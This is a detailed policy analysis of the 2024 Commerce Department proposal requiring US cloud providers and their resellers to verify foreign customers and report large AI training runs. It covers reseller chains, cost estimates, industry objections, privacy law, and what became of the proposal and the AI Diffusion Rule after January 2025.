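A provider could have avoided the CIP requirement if Commerce approved its Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a plan for detecting and stopping misuse of accounts regardless of who held them. This was similar to what commenters had requested in 2021.

The plan would have had to identify warning signs, or red flags, that suited the provider's business, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. The provider would have had to detect these flags and respond to them, whether by watching the account, contacting the customer, accepting only trusted forms of payment, closing the account or calling the police. It could also have decided that a particular flag needed no response. Senior management or the board would have had to approve and oversee the plan, and the provider would have had to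 keep it up to date.

Commerce would judge whether the plan was strong enough for the provider's size and whether it adequately controlled resellers. It would also count in the provider's favor voluntary cooperation with criminal investigations and voluntary membership in a consortium. Consortium members would share signs of abuse using techniques that protect customers' privacy, and smaller firms would receive tools and advice. The proposal set no deadline for a decision, and Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time.

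The exemption would have mattered most to large providers, which are the most likely to have abuse teams already. An exempt company would not have had to verify a foreign customer's identity under the rule, so an investigator tracing an attack might have found good data on the account's behavior but little on who had opened it. The proposed rule's clauses also conflict over how much an exemption covers. One waives nearly all the requirements, while others waive only the customer checks and the related reports and inspections. The duty to report AI training remains under all of them.

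### Inspections and penalties

Providers without an exemption would have had to certify their customer identification programs (CIPs) to Commerce every year. Besides identity checks, the form would have covered the number of customers and employees, the company's business abroad, and the tools it used to detect attacks and large training runs. A new provider would have had to file one before serving its first foreign customer. Commerce could have required a provider to hand over its written CIP within ten days, fix shortcomings or undergo an audit.

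Failing to maintain a CIP, file a certification or report a training run would each have been a violation. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For an unreported training contract worth $50 million, the maximum would have been $100 million. Willful violations would have been crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce expected to treat unintentional violations as civil matters.

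### The government's estimate of firms and costs

Commerce was unsure how many companies the rule would cover, and its Bureau of Industry and Security estimated between 25 and 1,837. The lower figure is a core group of American providers, on the assumption that nobody in the country resells their services. The upper figure adds all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, because any of them might resell cloud services. Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably did not.

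The cost estimate inherits that range. This is the yearly cost to American companies, with one-time expenses spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate:

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,000 | $0.4 million |
| Writing a CIP | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
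| Annual certification | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| **Total** | **$277,000** | **$171.7 million** |

Firms that don't sell cloud services inflate the high total, but other assumptions push the estimate down. Commerce assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that were subject to the rule, and that checking each account would take a manager about 20 minutes, at a cost of $39. A thousand new foreign accounts a year may be realistic for a small host, but it is surely far too low for a hyperscaler that sells online around the world. At $39 each, a million such accounts would cost $39 million to check, more than half of the high estimate for customer checks at all 1,837 firms combined.

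The estimate also leaves out some obvious expenses. It includes the hours of managers and lawyers but not software for verifying documents or storing years of access logs. It covers only new accounts, although Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would also collect data from existing customers. It excludes foreign resellers' costs because Commerce did not know how many resellers there were and treated their expenses as falling on foreign companies. It also excludes the loss of customers who would switch to a non-American provider to avoid the questions.

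Commerce did not quantify the rule's benefits because it lacked the data. It argued that the harm from cyberattacks was undoubtedly high because so much of the economy relies on cloud services, but that argument doesn't show how much of the harm identity checks would prevent.

Commerce budgeted even less for its own work. It allowed $409,200 for two officials to spend ten hours each on every one of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but those figures come to $1,023,000. On the high estimate, 1,837 companies would have submitted certifications every year.

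## How far the 2024 proposal reached down a chain of resellers

An American cloud provider that sells through other companies may never deal with the people who use its machines. The 2024 proposal would have given American resellers the same duties as the providers they buy from, and would have required American companies to make their foreign resellers check customers too. This requirement clearly covered the first foreign reseller in a chain, but it is unclear whether it covered the next one, because Commerce described a foreign reseller differently in the preamble and in the regulatory text.

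Suppose a provider in Virginia owns servers and rents capacity to a reseller in Ohio. The Ohio company rents capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which rents capacity to a small host in Jakarta. The Jakarta host rents one server to a programmer in Cairo. None of them owns a share in any other, and both American companies have only American owners.

### Who is a provider and who is a reseller

A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. It does not have to own any hardware, so the Ohio reseller is a provider, like the Virginia company. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in the preamble. Any company organized under American law is a US person, so a Chinese cloud company's Delaware subsidiary would also be a US provider.

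Most of the duties fall on US providers "of U.S. IaaS products", meaning products owned by a US person or operated on US territory. Commerce considered a reseller's account to be an IaaS product itself, which would cover an American reselling capacity in a foreign company's data center abroad, who might otherwise have been left out. On that view, the rule would apply if the Ohio company also sold capacity in a Malaysian firm's data center, because it would own the account it was selling from, even though it owned none of the chips.

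The proposal defines a reseller as a person, American or foreign, with an account set up to offer the provider's IaaS products to others. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, was therefore wrong to complain that the proposal left "reseller" undefined, but its larger complaint has some merit. Many online services run on rented servers, and the proposal has no test for when a company that adds its own software to rented capacity is selling a new product rather than reselling.

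The coalition wanted the term to cover only resale that the provider had expressly authorized, and to exclude companies that rent servers to run their own applications. The definition of an IaaS product partly excludes these companies already, because a customer who cannot run software of their own choice on a service has not received an IaaS product. Commerce weakened this limit in the preamble by listing proxies and content delivery networks as IaaS.

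### The identity checks at each link

The clause numbers below are those of the proposed regulations.

| Link | Who would identify whom | Clause | Who would answer to Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia to Ohio | The Virginia provider establishes that the Ohio company and its owners are US persons | § 7.302(d) | The Virginia provider |
| Ohio to Singapore | The Ohio reseller identifies the Singapore company and its owners and verifies their identities | § 7.302(d) | The Ohio reseller |
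| Singapore to Jakarta | The Singapore reseller does the same for the Jakarta host | §§ 7.302(d), 7.303(b) | The Ohio reseller |
| Jakarta to Cairo | The Jakarta host identifies the programmer, or nobody has to, depending on the definition of a foreign reseller | §§ 7.301, 7.303 | The Ohio reseller, or nobody |

The Virginia provider may have little to do once it has verified that the Ohio company and its owners are US persons, because § 7.302(d)(2)(iv) then exempts the account from the rest of the regulations. In the preamble, Commerce made an exception for accounts that an American customer resells, even partly, to a foreign person. The regulatory text does not contain this exception, although one clause exempts only accounts opened "for use by" the US person, which might not include an account opened for resale. Even if the exception applied, the Virginia provider's duties would be unclear,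 because Commerce wrote about verifying the customer, here the Ohio company, and not about finding out who buys from it.

Another clause, Section 7.303(a), might still cover the Virginia provider. It applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell their products. The Virginia company has no contract with the Singapore one, but it supplies the servers and may have permitted the Ohio company to sell abroad. On a broad reading, both American companies would have to make sure that the Singapore reseller checks its customers, and the proposal does not divide the work between them. The Ohio company could adopt the Virginia provider's identification program by agreement, but no clause would transfer the Ohio company's liability to the provider.

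CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that Commerce had no authority to make providers and their foreign resellers collect and keep data on transactions involving only US persons. That argument is more persuasive for the account between Virginia and Ohio than for sales by the Singapore company, which always involve a foreign party.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that the owner of the infrastructure would need contact and payment details for people who had dealt only with a reseller. Resellers guard this information closely, and giving it to a supplier could undercut their business.

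The proposal mostly avoids this problem. A customer is someone who contracts with a provider for an account, so the Virginia provider's customer is the Ohio company, and each company identifies only the next one down. The Singapore reseller would send the Ohio company its procedures and some figures about its business, but not a customer list. But section 7.302(e)(2) would make US providers keep certain records for two years, and the paragraph before it includes records on customers who buy from a foreign reseller. Read literally, this would require the Ohio company to keep copies of the Singapore company's files, though Commerce more likely meant each company to keep its own.

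### What the Ohio company owed for its foreign reseller

Commerce has little power over a company in Singapore, so it planned to enforce the rules through the American supplier. Before supplying a new foreign reseller, the Ohio company would have had to notify Commerce and certify the reseller's identification program. It would then have had to:

- collect information from the reseller and file a new certification every year
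- keep a copy of the written program and produce it within ten days of a request
- correct any shortcomings that Commerce found in the program
- tell Commerce if the reseller changed the person in charge of the program

Commerce expected to give American companies up to a year to arrange all this. It assumed that between a quarter and three quarters of them had at least one foreign reseller. It estimated that each of those companies would need 120 hours of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's to teach its resellers the rules, whether it had one foreign reseller or 500.

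Reports on AI training would also have passed up the chain, and these would have named the customer. The Singapore reseller would have had to report a large training run to the Ohio company within 15 days of the transaction or of either company learning about it. But the Ohio company would have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction itself. If a customer had agreed to such a run on 1 March and the reseller had learned of it on 25 March, the reseller's report would have been due by 9 April, after the Ohio company's deadline of 31 March.

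A reseller had to report any transaction it knew of, by or for a foreign person, that could result in the training of a qualifying model, even if that person was not its own customer. If the Singapore company knew that one of the Jakarta host's customers was training such a model, it would have had to report this, even if it lacked most of the customer details that the form required.

The proposal had separate procedures for resellers that broke the rules. Under § 7.308(f), if a reseller failed to report AI training, the American company would first have to warn it and ask for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the failure continued, the company would have to suspend supply until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

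Section 7.303(e), on failures in the identification program, is harsher and less clear. When the Ohio company receives evidence that the reseller has no working program, or is not making a good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it must take steps to close the reseller's account. If the company knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days. It is hard to see what the reseller could usefully fix once its account is closing. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that the American company would close the accounts associated with malicious activity and end the whole relationship within 30 days, with no mention of a chance to fix the problem.

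BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge its good faith. It asked Commerce to drop lack of good faith as a ground for closing an account. The clause partly meets the objection, because the duty begins only when a provider receives evidence. But a provider must also end the relationship if continuing it "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use, regardless of what the provider knows. BSA reasonably asked how a provider was supposed to assess that risk.

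Under § 7.309(a)(3), the Ohio company would have violated the rule by continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that lacked a proper program. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) concluded that the federal government had no direct way to enforce the program against the reseller. That seems right about the program, but § 7.309(a)(8) would also have forbidden anyone to make false statements to Commerce, including "indirectly through any other person". If the Singapore company had lied in the information it gave the Ohio company for a certification, it might have broken that rule, though Commerce could have found it hard to collect a penalty in Singapore.

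The Ohio company could also have asked Commerce to exempt it from these duties for a particular reseller, if that reseller had a good enough program against abuse. The duties on AI training would still have applied, and the Ohio company would have had to notify Commerce about the program every year and make the reseller keep it up to date.

### Whether the rule covered a second foreign reseller

In the preamble to the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security used "foreign reseller" for a foreign person that has established an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider" in order to resell. If a Singapore company with such an account resold to a host in Jakarta, which then resold to a programmer in Cairo, the Singapore company would have to identify the host. But the host's only account is with the Singapore company, so on this description it is a customer rather than a foreign reseller,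 and nobody would have to identify the programmer.

The binding definition in § 7.301 does not contain the words "with a U.S. IaaS provider". It covers a foreign person that has established an IaaS account to supply others, and the definition of an account does not specify who the seller must be. The Jakarta host therefore qualifies as a foreign reseller. The Ohio company would then have to ensure that the Jakarta host had its own identification program, and the host would have to identify the programmer. By the same reasoning, the duty would continue through any number of further foreign resellers.

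Davis Wright Tremaine gave the narrower version in its summary without discussing the difference. Commerce took the wording in § 7.301 from Executive Order 14110, so the ambiguity predates the proposal.

Several other clauses support the wider reading. Section 7.303(a) covers providers that enable or allow resale as well as those that contract for it, which suggests that a foreign reseller need not be a direct customer. The Ohio company must also submit a certification form for the Singapore company with the same information it gives about itself, including a list of foreign resellers and the procedures for making them keep identification programs. These items make sense only if a foreign reseller can have foreign resellers of its own, although Commerce may have reused the American providers' form without considering this.

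The cross-references look carelessly drafted and are weak evidence for either reading. Paragraph (c) of § 7.302 requires US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers have identification programs. Three clauses, including paragraph (c) itself, list paragraph (c) among the requirements for a foreign reseller's program. If this was deliberate, the Singapore company would have to demand a program from the Jakarta host. But § 7.303(b), which sets out the main requirements for foreign resellers' programs, omits paragraph (c). Paragraph (c) also mentions only the duties of US providers, so it is hard to know how a Singapore company would comply.

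The phrase "lessee or sub-lessee" in the order that Trump signed in 2021 is better evidence. If the Singapore company is the lessee, the Jakarta host is the sub-lessee, and the narrower reading is enough to satisfy the order. But "sub-lessee" can also include everyone further down, and Commerce seems to have read it that way at first. In its 2021 request for comments, it was concerned that providers might lack records on their customers "or the lessees and sub-lessees of those customers". Here the Ohio company's customer is the Singapore reseller, the reseller's lessee is the Jakarta host, and the sub-lessee is the programmer in Cairo.

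By 2024 the term had become less prominent. Commerce quoted it in the preamble to explain why American resellers count as providers, but it doesn't appear in the definitions or the section on foreign resellers. Commerce may have thought covering American resellers was enough to deal with sub-lessees. The order therefore supports the wider reading but doesn't require it.

The wider reading would have been hard to enforce. The Ohio company has no contract with the Jakarta host, so it would have had to make the Singapore company impose the program. If the Jakarta host then failed to check its customers, § 7.303(e) would require the Ohio company to end "the reseller relationship", but it has no such relationship with the host. The Ohio company could cut off the Singapore company, though no clause clearly treats the host's failure as the Singapore company's. The violation in § 7.309(a)(3) is continuing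 to transact with a failing foreign reseller, and the Ohio company does not transact with the Jakarta host. Commerce might have had to rely on the general ban on violating the regulations.

On balance, the text supports the view that the Jakarta host was covered, but it gives Commerce only a weak basis for penalizing an American company if the host did nothing. Commerce could have settled the question with a few words in a final rule, such as the phrase "direct or indirect" used to describe access in the remote access rule of November 2026.

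Commerce could have used special measures under either reading. It could have made a finding against any foreign person who offers US IaaS products used in cyberattacks, whether or not that person's own supplier was American. It could then have barred American companies from keeping any account that "involves" that person, including a reseller's account. A finding against the Jakarta host could have forced the Ohio company to restrict or close the Singapore company's account. But Commerce would first have had to learn that the Jakarta host existed and that attackers were using it.

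### Foreign subsidiaries of American providers

Suppose the Virginia provider has a subsidiary in Ireland. An American company's foreign branches are part of a US person, but a company organized under Irish law is not. Commerce stated in the preamble that a foreign subsidiary is not a US provider, in response to commenters who argued that the 2021 order dealt with threats from US IaaS products and not with what foreign subsidiaries sell.

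The effect of the exclusion depends on who owns the servers. If the Irish company owns servers in Dublin and rents them out, no US person directly owns the product and nobody operates it on US territory. The proposal would then have required no identity checks, unless Commerce treated the parent as the owner of everything its subsidiary has. If the Virginia parent owns the servers and the Irish company sells the capacity, the Irish company looks like a foreign reseller of a US product, and the parent would have had to make it check its customers. This assumes that the arrangement between parent and subsidiary is an "account", but the proposal has no clause on dealings within a corporate group.

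### Foreign companies with servers in the United States

A Dutch company might put its own servers in a rented room in Virginia and sell access to them from Amsterdam. Its product is a US IaaS product because the company operates it on US territory. But the duties fall on US providers, and the company is a US provider only if it is a US person.

The definition of a US person includes "any person located in the United States", and a person can be a company. A Dutch company with an office and staff in Virginia would probably count, but its status is less clear if it has only servers there. If it is not a US person, it is not a foreign reseller either, because it uses its own servers and has no IaaS account with anyone. Its landlord supplies space and electricity, not computing. Nobody would then have to identify the people using a US product.

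Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) reads the proposal in a way that would close this gap, counting an organization as US-based if a US person owns it or if it operates within the United States. But the 2021 order and the proposed text both apply that test to the product, not to the company offering it. This reading would also cover the Irish subsidiary, which Commerce had expressly excluded. Still, the final rule needed to explain the definitions better if a law firm could read them this way.

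### American customers who resell or share access

An American who rented servers and sold part of the capacity would have become a US provider, even if the supplier had not authorized the resale, because the proposed definition covered any US person that offered an IaaS product. A consultant in Chicago who charged a client in Warsaw to use two rented servers, and let the client install any software on them, would have needed a written identification program and an annual certification.

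The proposal treated sharing access differently from reselling it. If an American company gives its engineer in Warsaw a login, it is not offering a product, and the engineer is not a customer, because only the company has contracted for the account. The cloud provider would establish that the company and its owners were US persons, but it would not have to identify the staff. Commerce's exception in the preamble for American accounts mentions only resale to foreigners and new foreign owners. Covering foreign users in general would have required checks on the overseas employees of every American company that uses the cloud, which Commerce did not propose.

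Free access for an outside partner, such as a foreign university working with an American one, is harder to classify. The American university might be a provider, because the definition of an IaaS product includes free offerings. But the partner is a customer only if it has contracted for an account. An account requires a formal business relationship with recorded transactions, and an informal loan of computing time may not qualify.

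## The objections to the 2024 proposal and what became of it

Commerce received 522 submissions on the proposal by the 29 April 2024 deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The main trade groups and the largest providers agreed that hackers should not be able to hide on American servers, but they wanted Commerce to drop the identity checks or greatly narrow them. Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024). Amazon Web Services raised security concerns, according to Friedman's *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (2024).

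US agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule. Commerce did not issue one, so the best replies to these objections come from the proposal's text, its few supporters and sometimes the objectors themselves.

### Hackers who lie about who they are

Several filings repeated NSTAC's argument that hackers would defeat the identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, lists several ways around them: paying with a stolen card, hiding behind shell companies, or buying a login to an account that someone else has already verified. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia tend to steal legitimate logins and so look like Americans. He also cited a security firm's finding that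 in 2023 an intruder who had broken into one machine took 62 minutes on average to move to others on the victim's network, and the fastest took two minutes. Stored passport scans would not help a defender respond that quickly, though they may help an investigator months later.

Some of the most dangerous hackers never become cloud customers. ITIF and CCIA both cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that works through hijacked routers and other people's valid accounts. It kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

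All this shows that the rule would have missed the most capable attackers, not that it would have achieved nothing. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepted that identity checks would not stop every abuse but still called them an important first step, because they would help providers notice suspicious customers and might deter some. Many offenders are less determined than a foreign intelligence service. In the 2021 round of comments, for instance, the film industry wanted strict checks on foreign customers to identify the people who run pirate sites, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*.

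ITIF recommended designing any check on the assumption that the people it most needs to catch will try hardest to beat it, which even supporters of the proposal should accept. The proposal fell well short of that standard because it set no minimum quality for identity documents.

### What the banking figures show

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited evidence from banks, which have checked their customers' identities for decades. In a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software, global banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a single customer review. Ninety-seven percent had 500 to 3,000 full-time employees doing this work, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Those ranges imply at most eight reviews per employee per month, and possibly fewer than one.

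Commerce had allowed 20 minutes and $39 per account. Even the cheapest bank review cost about 13 times as much. But a review that takes a month or more is surely an investigation of a company with complicated ownership, and most people renting a small server would not need such an extensive check. The survey better indicates the cost of checking large corporate customers, whose beneficial owners the provider would have had to identify and verify.

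None of these figures measures whether the checks deter crime. Voci knew of no study comparing identity checks in banking with those proposed for the cloud. The coalition complained that in three years neither Commerce nor NSTAC had found evidence that the checks would work. A fairly easy test would have been to compare abuse rates at national domain registries that verify the people who register web addresses with rates at registries that don't. The coalition, ITIF and the Chamber offered no such comparison either. Their filings make a good case that identity checks are expensive but a much weaker one that they are useless.

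ITIF gave some reasons to expect worse results in the cloud than in banking. A bank can see the transactions it reports, while an IaaS provider generally cannot see what its customers are doing on the servers they rent. US law also protects banks that report suspicions, but cloud providers would have had no equivalent protection. These objections apply mostly to suspicious-activity reports, which officials had mentioned as a model but the proposal did not require. They matter less for a rule that mainly requires providers to keep records until an investigator requests them.

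### Customers who might leave

NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online businesses, warned that many foreign customers who disliked the identity checks would rent from companies that didn't require them. ITIF expected delays because electronic identification was not widely available and staff would have to check documents by hand in many languages. Voci was more concerned that the checks would strengthen the case for rules, already under consideration in several European countries, to keep European data out of American clouds. He also noted that Chinese providers were selling below cost in emerging markets.

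These filings don't estimate how many customers would have left, and the effect depends on who they were. An honest company's move to a foreign cloud is simply a loss. A hacker who moves abroad can no longer disguise their traffic as domestic, but American investigators may then find it harder to get any records.

Voci suggested limiting the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting customers from allies and close trading partners. This would have spared much ordinary business, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument that hackers conceal where they are, because they could have claimed to be from an exempt country to avoid the checks.

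Feldgoise and Dohmen shared the objectors' concern that the rule would not cover foreign providers, but they didn't think the identity checks had to wait for allied governments to act. They proposed that Commerce persuade those governments to adopt similar checks. I think their approach is better for checks aimed at hackers who specifically want American servers, though it would not have helped much against those who only want a cheap server anywhere.

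### The cost to small hosts

One member of the coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a Customer Identification Program. The company would have had to add document checks and secure storage to a sign-up system built for billing.

If that estimate is right, Commerce's figures are far too low. Spread over ten years at the department's 7 percent discount rate, $1 million comes to about $142,000 a year. For 1,837 companies, that is about $262 million a year, well above Commerce's high estimate of $171.7 million for the entire rule. However, the $1 million figure comes from an unnamed company with an interest in the outcome. The coalition also thought Commerce had counted the wrong firms, and preferred a Census category for data processing and web hosting that includes more than 17,000. Many of those firms probably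 rent out no servers, so 17,000 is best treated as an upper limit.

CCIA also pointed out that some providers give away protection against denial-of-service attacks and the certificates that let websites encrypt their traffic. It argued that providers could not afford to do this if they had to check everyone who signed up, which would leave small businesses and charities less secure. Much of this problem came from Commerce's decision to count content delivery networks as IaaS, and the department could have solved it by excluding them.

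Commerce had refused to exempt small hosts because hackers would then use them. That is a good reason to deny them a full exemption, but not to rule out lighter duties. The proposal did say that each program should suit the provider's size and risks, but the coalition replied that the proposal never said how much checking was enough. With penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, a careful host would check every customer as thoroughly as it could. The coalition wanted safe harbors, meaning specified steps that would guarantee compliance, and Voci wanted tiers based on size, complexity and risk. Either would have helped, though the coalition's suggestion of judging risk partly by computing power suits AI better than hacking, since many attacks need only one cheap server.

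Both trade groups and the Chamber preferred the proposed exemption for providers with a good program against abuse. But applying would have been risky for a small host. CCIA noted that Commerce could revoke an exemption without notice or appeal. Voci asked that applicants not have to build an identification program while they waited, and that they get at least two years to build one after a decision. The coalition pointed out that the warning signs an exempt provider had to consider included suspicious identity documents, which a provider would see only if it collected such documents.

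### Privacy and the Stored Communications Act

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) filed the most careful privacy objection. It expected that many Americans would have to show a passport or green card, because foreigners in the United States can also get driver's licenses and a license therefore wouldn't prove that someone was a US person. It also expected providers to keep copies in case of an audit. CDT somewhat overstated the problem. It described a US person as a citizen or permanent resident, but the proposal also included anyone located in the United States, so a provider might have accepted other evidence. Still, CDT reasonably asked Commerce to specify what evidence was acceptable and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

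Foreign customers faced a greater risk because providers would keep their records for at least two years after an account closed. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that these records would attract hackers and government orders to hand over the data. CCIA feared that foreign governments would demand records from resellers, or copy the rule to find dissidents and journalists. The proposal reduced the risk slightly by letting providers keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. They would still have to keep the rest of the file.

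CDT and CCIA both expected the proposal to conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. The GDPR accepts a legal duty as grounds for processing personal data only when the duty comes from EU or member-state law. European banks have such a duty to keep identity records, but an American provider following the US rule would have needed some other justification.

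The most serious legal objection concerned the reports on AI training. The Stored Communications Act limits what companies that store or process data for the public may tell the US government about their customers. As CDT explained, the government generally needs at least a subpoena for a customer's name, address and payment details, and may need a court order for access logs. The proposal would have made providers send this information to Commerce without a subpoena or court order. CDT relied partly on an analysis by Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, who had directed law enforcement matters at Google. They argued that the general powers in IEEPA could not override such a specific statute.

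Commerce might have answered that the act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, and that providers could write that consent into their contracts. But a court might well doubt that customers had freely consented to a term the government had in effect required. CDT dismissed the consent exception without discussing such a clause.

The objection does not cover the identity checks. CDT conceded that keeping the records raised no problem under the act, because investigators would still need legal process to obtain them.

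CCIA also pointed out that IEEPA does not let the president regulate "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, and argued that a rule covering content delivery networks and proxies would do so. This argument is strong for services that mostly carry other people's content but weaker for server rental, so it gave Commerce another reason to narrow its definition.

### What a provider can see of AI training

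The proposal would have required providers to report large training runs they knew about. The coalition replied that providers cannot monitor the software on customers' servers, and that few employ anyone who could tell whether a model met the government's conditions. It wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement. Voci objected more narrowly that providers have no direct access to a customer's training methods or security practices.

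But he also set out what a provider can normally see. He proposed requiring a report only when a foreign customer used export-controlled AI chips to perform a specified number of operations, such as 10^26, within a limited period, such as three months. That is close to what Heim and colleagues had thought feasible, and it undercuts the claim that providers know nothing useful. The time limit would have created a loophole, though. A customer with 20,000 H100s, about half as many as it takes to reach 10^26 operations in three months, could pass that total in six months without triggering a report.

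The coalition had a stronger case against Commerce's plan to set the technical conditions through interpretive rules. Courts let an agency skip public comment when it only explains an existing duty, but not when it adds to one, and a numerical threshold for who must report looks like an addition.

Feldgoise and Dohmen asked why Commerce wanted to monitor training, since the harm depends largely on how people use a finished model. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which anyone could download, and a report on training would reveal nothing about them. They also thought the definition would cover most recent language models, since a model that can write code can help a hacker. They considered a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best available test. They advised Commerce to postpone the reports until allies had adopted complementary rules, because foreign developers would otherwise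 have a reason to leave American clouds. Voci wanted separate rules for identity checks and AI reports, which would have let the checks go ahead while Commerce dealt with the Stored Communications Act.

### The proposal after January 2025

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of 2024. None appeared.

On 16 January 2025 President Biden signed a broad cybersecurity order and sent it to Congress in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025). Section 9 of the order relied on the emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015 and cited Order 13984, from 2021, as one of the orders that had amended that emergency. Biden evidently still treated Order 13984 as in force four days before he left office.

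Section 9 rewrote the criteria under which the Treasury can freeze a hacker's American assets, but it did not change the identity checks. The criteria include providing technological support or services for attacks such as ransomware, so the Treasury could sanction a foreign host that rents servers to a ransomware gang, even though the 2024 proposal could not have made that host check its customers. American providers may not deal with anyone on the sanctions list, which gives them a reason to compare customers' names with it, but section 9 did not require them to verify that the names were real.

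President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Revoking it did not revoke his own order of 2021, so the parts of the proposal fared differently:

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Legal basis after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and records on American providers' foreign customers | 13984 | Intact |
| Special measures against countries or persons | 13984 | Intact |
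| Exemption for providers that deter abuse | 13984 | Intact |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | Mainly 14110 | Doubtful |
| Reports on AI training | 14110 | Gone |

The legal basis for the reseller checks is doubtful because only Order 14110 expressly told Commerce to make American providers responsible for them. Commerce could still cite the words "lessee or sub-lessee" in the 2021 order. The default threshold of 10^26 operations also ended when Order 14110 was revoked. IEEPA did not change, so a president could restore either part with a new order.

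AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in a copy dated 18 March 2025. Commerce appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. It is unclear whether the rule is on the latest regulatory agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules. Order 13984 also appears to remain in force, though it depends on an emergency that the president must renew every year. Commerce could in principle still finalize the identity-check rule on that basis. For now, American providers have no duty under either order to identify their foreign customers.

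## The AI Diffusion Rule and the duties it placed on data center operators

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It regulated cloud companies as buyers of chips, whereas the 2024 proposal would have regulated them as sellers of a service. The rule required a company to have a license, or an exception from licensing, to ship an advanced AI chip to any foreign country. Many of these permissions came with conditions on what the owner did with the chips afterwards, including what it let cloud customers do with them.

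The rule was based on export control law, so it could bind a Malaysian data center that the 2024 proposal could not have reached. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination, so it covered chips made in Taiwan wherever they were shipped. The license requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit of area was high enough. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

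BIS argued that training the most advanced models required large clusters of these chips, so it could limit who trained such models by limiting where the clusters were located. Customers everywhere could still use finished models over the internet. The agency also wanted to see where chips were going, because Chinese companies had been buying them through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

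Export law let BIS issue the rule without first asking for public comment. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. They never had to do either, because on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

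### Three groups of countries

The first group was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company in one of the partners could import any number of chips without a license if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in the group. It only had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them out for certain training runs.

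Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China, were at the other extreme. BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse a license for them.

According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, was in the middle group. This included some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, and several countries with fast-growing data center industries. One was Malaysia, which had been on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

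The nationality of a company's ultimate parent mattered as well as the location of the data center. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gave the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. If Geely counted as its ultimate parent, Volvo could not have used the exception for partner countries, even for a data center in Sweden.

### Country caps and small orders

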